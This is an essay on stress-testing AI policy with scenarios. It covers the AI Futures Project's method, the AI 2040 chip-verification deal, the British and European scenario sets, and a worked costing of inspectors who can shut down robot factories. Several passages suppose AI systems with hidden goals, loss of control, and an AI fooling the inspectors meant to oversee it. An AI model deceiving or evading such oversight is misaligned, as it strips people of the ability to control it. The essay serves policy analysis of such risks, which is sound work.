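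The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from each answer about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The questions that would have answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Eight is a small number of forecasters, and the measure shows how much they expect to learn, not whether they would be right to change their minds.

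### How the AI Futures Project tests policies

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, challenges anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. It compares the story to a builder's blueprint, since a good blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but nobody should hire a builder who can't produce one.

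One of its examples is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the autumn of 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has to choose between using a system it may not be able to control and letting a Chinese company two months behind it take the lead. The threat of a lawsuit would have little effect on that choice. The team accepts that such a law could help in other futures. For modest policies like this, it suggests writing a story in which the policy does matter, then asking how likely that story is and how much the author had to contrive events to make the policy matter.

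The team also asks whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests. This check catches stories in which nobody tries to cheat on a treaty, but it can also lead an author to leave out realistic delays by accident. A ministry may see in March where its interests lie and not act on them until November, and an author who keeps asking what each player would sensibly do next will probably have the ministry act in March. The team accepts that people may act against their own interests, for example through ignorance or failure to coordinate, but wants the story to state the reason.

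Scenario scrutiny did expose a missing delay in the team's own work. While writing its next scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could take over coding. A solid agreement would need technology for checking what goes on inside the other side's datacentres, and much of it didn't exist. So the team added a crash programme earlier in the story, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American effort to produce Covid vaccines. It also changed which policies it wanted to see now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the new scenario, says the technology would take one or two years to get ready and that he has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

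The team acknowledges the method's drawbacks. Writing a detailed story can make the writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. They may also become attached to one future and choose policies that work only there. Readers can't tell from a story which details its conclusion depends on. Outside reviewers and writing several stories with different starting points help with all of these problems.

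### A plan that relies on delay

The finished scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), came out in July 2026. In it, the two governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a proposal, but *AI 2040* presents the effects of adopting it as predictions.

Part of this plan depends on friction slowing down a government that cheats. Alexander explains that the two countries expect to find about 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips and move them to datacentres that both can inspect. The team assumes that one government hides the other 1.5% and trains a dangerous military AI on them. It calculates that the secret project, with so few chips, would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion, which gives everyone else about a decade to learn how to make AI safe. If the project needed only five years, the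 plan would be in serious trouble, so this delay deserves at least as much checking as any permit in *AI 2027*.

The plan also leaves out many of the obstacles it would face in America. Alexander writes that America makes only good choices in the story because the authors decided it would, while other countries behave as they normally do. Dave Friedman, who writes a newsletter, objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He points out that private companies own the datacentres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He adds that, in the project's own assessment, core verification work, including physical inspection, is either not started or not on track. Yet the story goes from early prototypes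 to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

He is right that the story can't show whether Washington would adopt the plan. But it can help show whether the plan would work if Washington did, which is a reasonable thing to ask first. According to Friedman, individual authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and the team puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the 48% assumes that the deal is made, the chance of a deal that lasts ten years in good shape is only about 2–8%.

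The deal may still be worth recommending despite its low odds, since the alternatives may be worse. But the low odds make it important to know which parts would be useful without the deal, such as verification research. Friedman, who thinks the grand bargain is unrealistic, calls that research a sensible investment and would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections.

### The British and European scenarios

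Governments more often test a plan against several futures than write a single future to fit it. GO-Science published its five AI scenarios for 2030 in June 2026. In the slowest, laws and safety worries limit how much AI may do on its own. In the fastest, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029, has hidden goals, and controls critical systems. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists what departments should do with the scenarios. They should check where a plan fails in each future, look for adaptations that keep recurring, and decide what to measure to tell which future is arriving. They can also choose a future they like and work backwards from 2030 to find the steps that would lead to it, a method called backcasting.

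The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built the scenarios in *The future of AI* differently. Its researchers began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gave them 512 combinations (2⁹), and they discarded any that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. After comments from 20 experts, the final set had five scenarios, each with two endings.

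Centre for Future Generations removed most of the friction when it cut its list from 25 factors to nine. It dropped chip shortages and a disruption of supplies from Taiwan because it classed them as causes of other factors. A yes-or-no question also can't show that something happened four years late. The researchers included some friction when they estimated the size of training runs, by letting growth slow over time to account for limited electricity and chip production. They deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption.

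One of the British scenarios is especially useful for testing a policy against everyday delays and costs. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker can, but scarce computing power and legal and practical obstacles keep people involved in most tasks. In its "Plateau" scenario, CFG also assumes that businesses take years to adopt AI, but there AI itself stops improving much. A department that tested its plan only against "Plateau" might conclude that slow adoption and weak AI always go together.

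CFG considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it. As with war games, the share of endings in which a policy works therefore doesn't measure how likely the policy is to work.

### One procedure

These methods cover different parts of the problem, so a team could combine them like this:

1. Name the decision, the options, and the date by which somebody has to choose.
2. Mark the steps in the scenario that are load-bearing for that decision.
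3. List the frictions for every actor, including the AI, its makers, their rivals and whoever is trying to control them.
4. Give each load-bearing step a range of durations, taken from similar past cases where there are any.
5. Combine the durations into a range of dates, usually by simulation.
6. Invite critics to break the chain. They should look for ways round the obstacles as well as for new ones.
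7. See whether the best option changes.

The order of the steps matters because a team that starts with the frictions can spend months on details that affect no decision. If the same option is best for every plausible date, the team can stop forecasting and carry out that option.

### Working it on the robot factories

Suppose that in January 2027 a government takes the industrial build-up in *AI 2027* seriously and wants inspectors who can enter a robot factory and cut the power by hand. It has to decide whether to fund them for 2028 and 2029, when most of the scenario's build-up happens, or set up a smaller permanent service.

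The killing depends on the factories but the earlier loss of control does not, so the inspectors could help only with the killing. A government worried about what happens inside datacentres would need another test.

The builders have to get the zones approved, convert factories, find enough gearboxes and other parts, and make the production lines reliable. Hiring and training the inspectors might take 18 months. The AI loses little by waiting, though it needs human mechanics in the meantime. If Chinese factories open without inspections, American manufacturers will press for an exemption.

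The durations below for converting factories roughly follow real conversion and building times. The other durations and all of the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the zones | 2 months (30%) | 6 months (40%) | 18 months (30%) |
| Convert the factories | 6 months (50%) | 10 months (30%) | 24 months (20%) |
| Expand the supply of parts | 6 months (20%) | 18 months (50%) | 36 months (30%) |
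| Make the production lines reliable | 3 months (30%) | 6 months (40%) | 12 months (30%) |

Factories and parts can proceed at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts:

total = zones + the longer of (factories, parts) + reliable production

A full model would draw thousands of random cases. Here, four stages with three possible lengths each make only 81 combinations, few enough to work through one by one if the stages are independent. The timeline starts in January 2028 and ends when production reaches a million robots a month. Superintelligent managers might speed up the physical work, so the table also includes results with every stage except the first going two or five times faster. The scenario assumes roughly five.

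| Speed of physical work | Chance of finishing by December 2028, as in the story | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1% | November 2029 | December 2030 | June 2032 |
| Twice as fast | 7% | January 2029 | October 2029 | December 2030 |
| Five times as fast | 56% | July 2028 | December 2028 | February 2030 |

Parts cause the most delay at human speed, but politics causes the most at five times that speed. At that faster speed, the factories always finish within 16 months if the zones take no more than six months to approve, and always finish late if approval takes 18 months. People who accept the fivefold speed-up but disagree about the date could therefore learn more by studying how fast a frightened government can pass a zone law than by arguing about parts such as gearboxes.

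### A policy that survives a three-year delay

Suppose the build-up runs three years late and the factories reach a million robots a month in December 2031. The temporary inspectors would have left two years earlier, but the permanent service could still work just as well as in 2028.

Three years isn't an especially long delay to test, since these invented figures give a 17% chance of a longer one at human speed. Much shorter delays would also keep the factories from reaching full output before the temporary service closes. The chance that they reach it only after the service closes is 86% at human speed, 43% at double speed and 10% at five times human speed.

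For illustration, suppose the temporary service costs $1 billion, the permanent one costs $1.5 billion up to the end of 2032, and having no inspectors when the factories reach full output causes $10 billion of damage.

| Option | Cost if on time | Cost if three years late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary service | $1 billion | $11 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Permanent service | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

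The permanent service costs an extra $0.5 billion, which is 5% of $10 billion, so on average it is the better buy if there is more than a 5% chance that the factories finish after 2029. The chance is above 5% at all three speeds, so the government can choose the permanent service without first deciding how much faster a superintelligence would build.

It has to answer the question if it wants to wait until the zones appear before hiring inspectors. Inspectors hired in January 2028 would be ready in July 2029, since friction slows them too and no superintelligence is speeding up their training. At human speed, the factories have a 6% chance of reaching full output before then, so waiting looks fairly safe, but at five times human speed the chance is 70%.

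Critics could still find ways for the plan to fail. In a premortem, they might imagine that the inspectors relied on the AI to tell them which switches to test, that Congress cut the service's budget in 2030 after noticing it had never inspected a robot factory, or that the AI kept human workers and didn't need the factories at all. The government could deal with the first two problems by requiring inspectors to practise without AI and by guaranteeing the service a small budget for several years. Better inspections wouldn't prevent the third, because the AI would pose the same danger without the factories.

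The $10 billion damage estimate may also be wrong. It would be far too low if the inspectors were the only thing preventing human extinction. If the AI could easily fool them, their absence would do no damage, and paying for either service would waste the government's money. With the fivefold speed-up, the temporary service becomes the better buy when the damage is less than about $5 billion.

### When no past case is close enough

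Reference-class forecasting requires a set of similar past cases. Convergence Analysis argues that many questions about AI catastrophe have no clear set, because there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to count. Splitting the scenario into parts helps somewhat, since governments have passed emergency laws before, and companies have converted factories and waited for electrical transformers.

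Even then, the choice of class can decide the answer, since an optimist picks wartime bomber plants and a pessimist picks nuclear power stations. It is better to calculate the dates with both. If the decision changes, it is worth arguing about which class fits. Past records are also least reliable where the scenario differs most from them, so the example includes the speed of a superintelligent manager as an open question, not as a correction based on data.

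### Padding the list

Anyone who wants a late date can get one by adding more delays. Ten more, each with a 30% chance of adding three months, push the date back nine months on average (10 × 0.3 × 3). Each delay may be realistic, but many will already be included in the data, so adding them counts them twice. For example, a factory that took 24 months to open took that long partly because its permits and parts were late.

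The simplest protection is to estimate how long a stage will take from the total time similar stages took, and to use the list of frictions only to spot gaps. Teams can also write the list before they calculate any dates and ask two people to check it, one who expects fast progress and one who doesn't. They need to list and check the AI's possible shortcuts in the same way.

### The price of waiting

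Better forecasts take time, and some options disappear during the wait. If verification technology takes two years to develop and the two governments want to use it in 2029, somebody has to start by 2027. If a team spends 2027 improving its estimate of the date instead, the technology may not be ready in 2029, even if the estimate is excellent.

Waiting may not improve the forecast much. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters were rewarded for persuading one another, but still disagreed about the risk from AI after months of debate. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding about two years earlier. A government that had waited for his estimate to settle would have lost eight months.

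Waiting for more information makes sense only if it could change the decision and would arrive before the deadline. It would be worth taking a few months to learn whether the inspectors could cut a factory's power without the AI's cooperation, because neither option would work if they couldn't. Meanwhile, the government could start on cheap, slow tasks, such as drafting the law and training the first 20 inspectors, and hold back most of the money until someone applies to build a zone.
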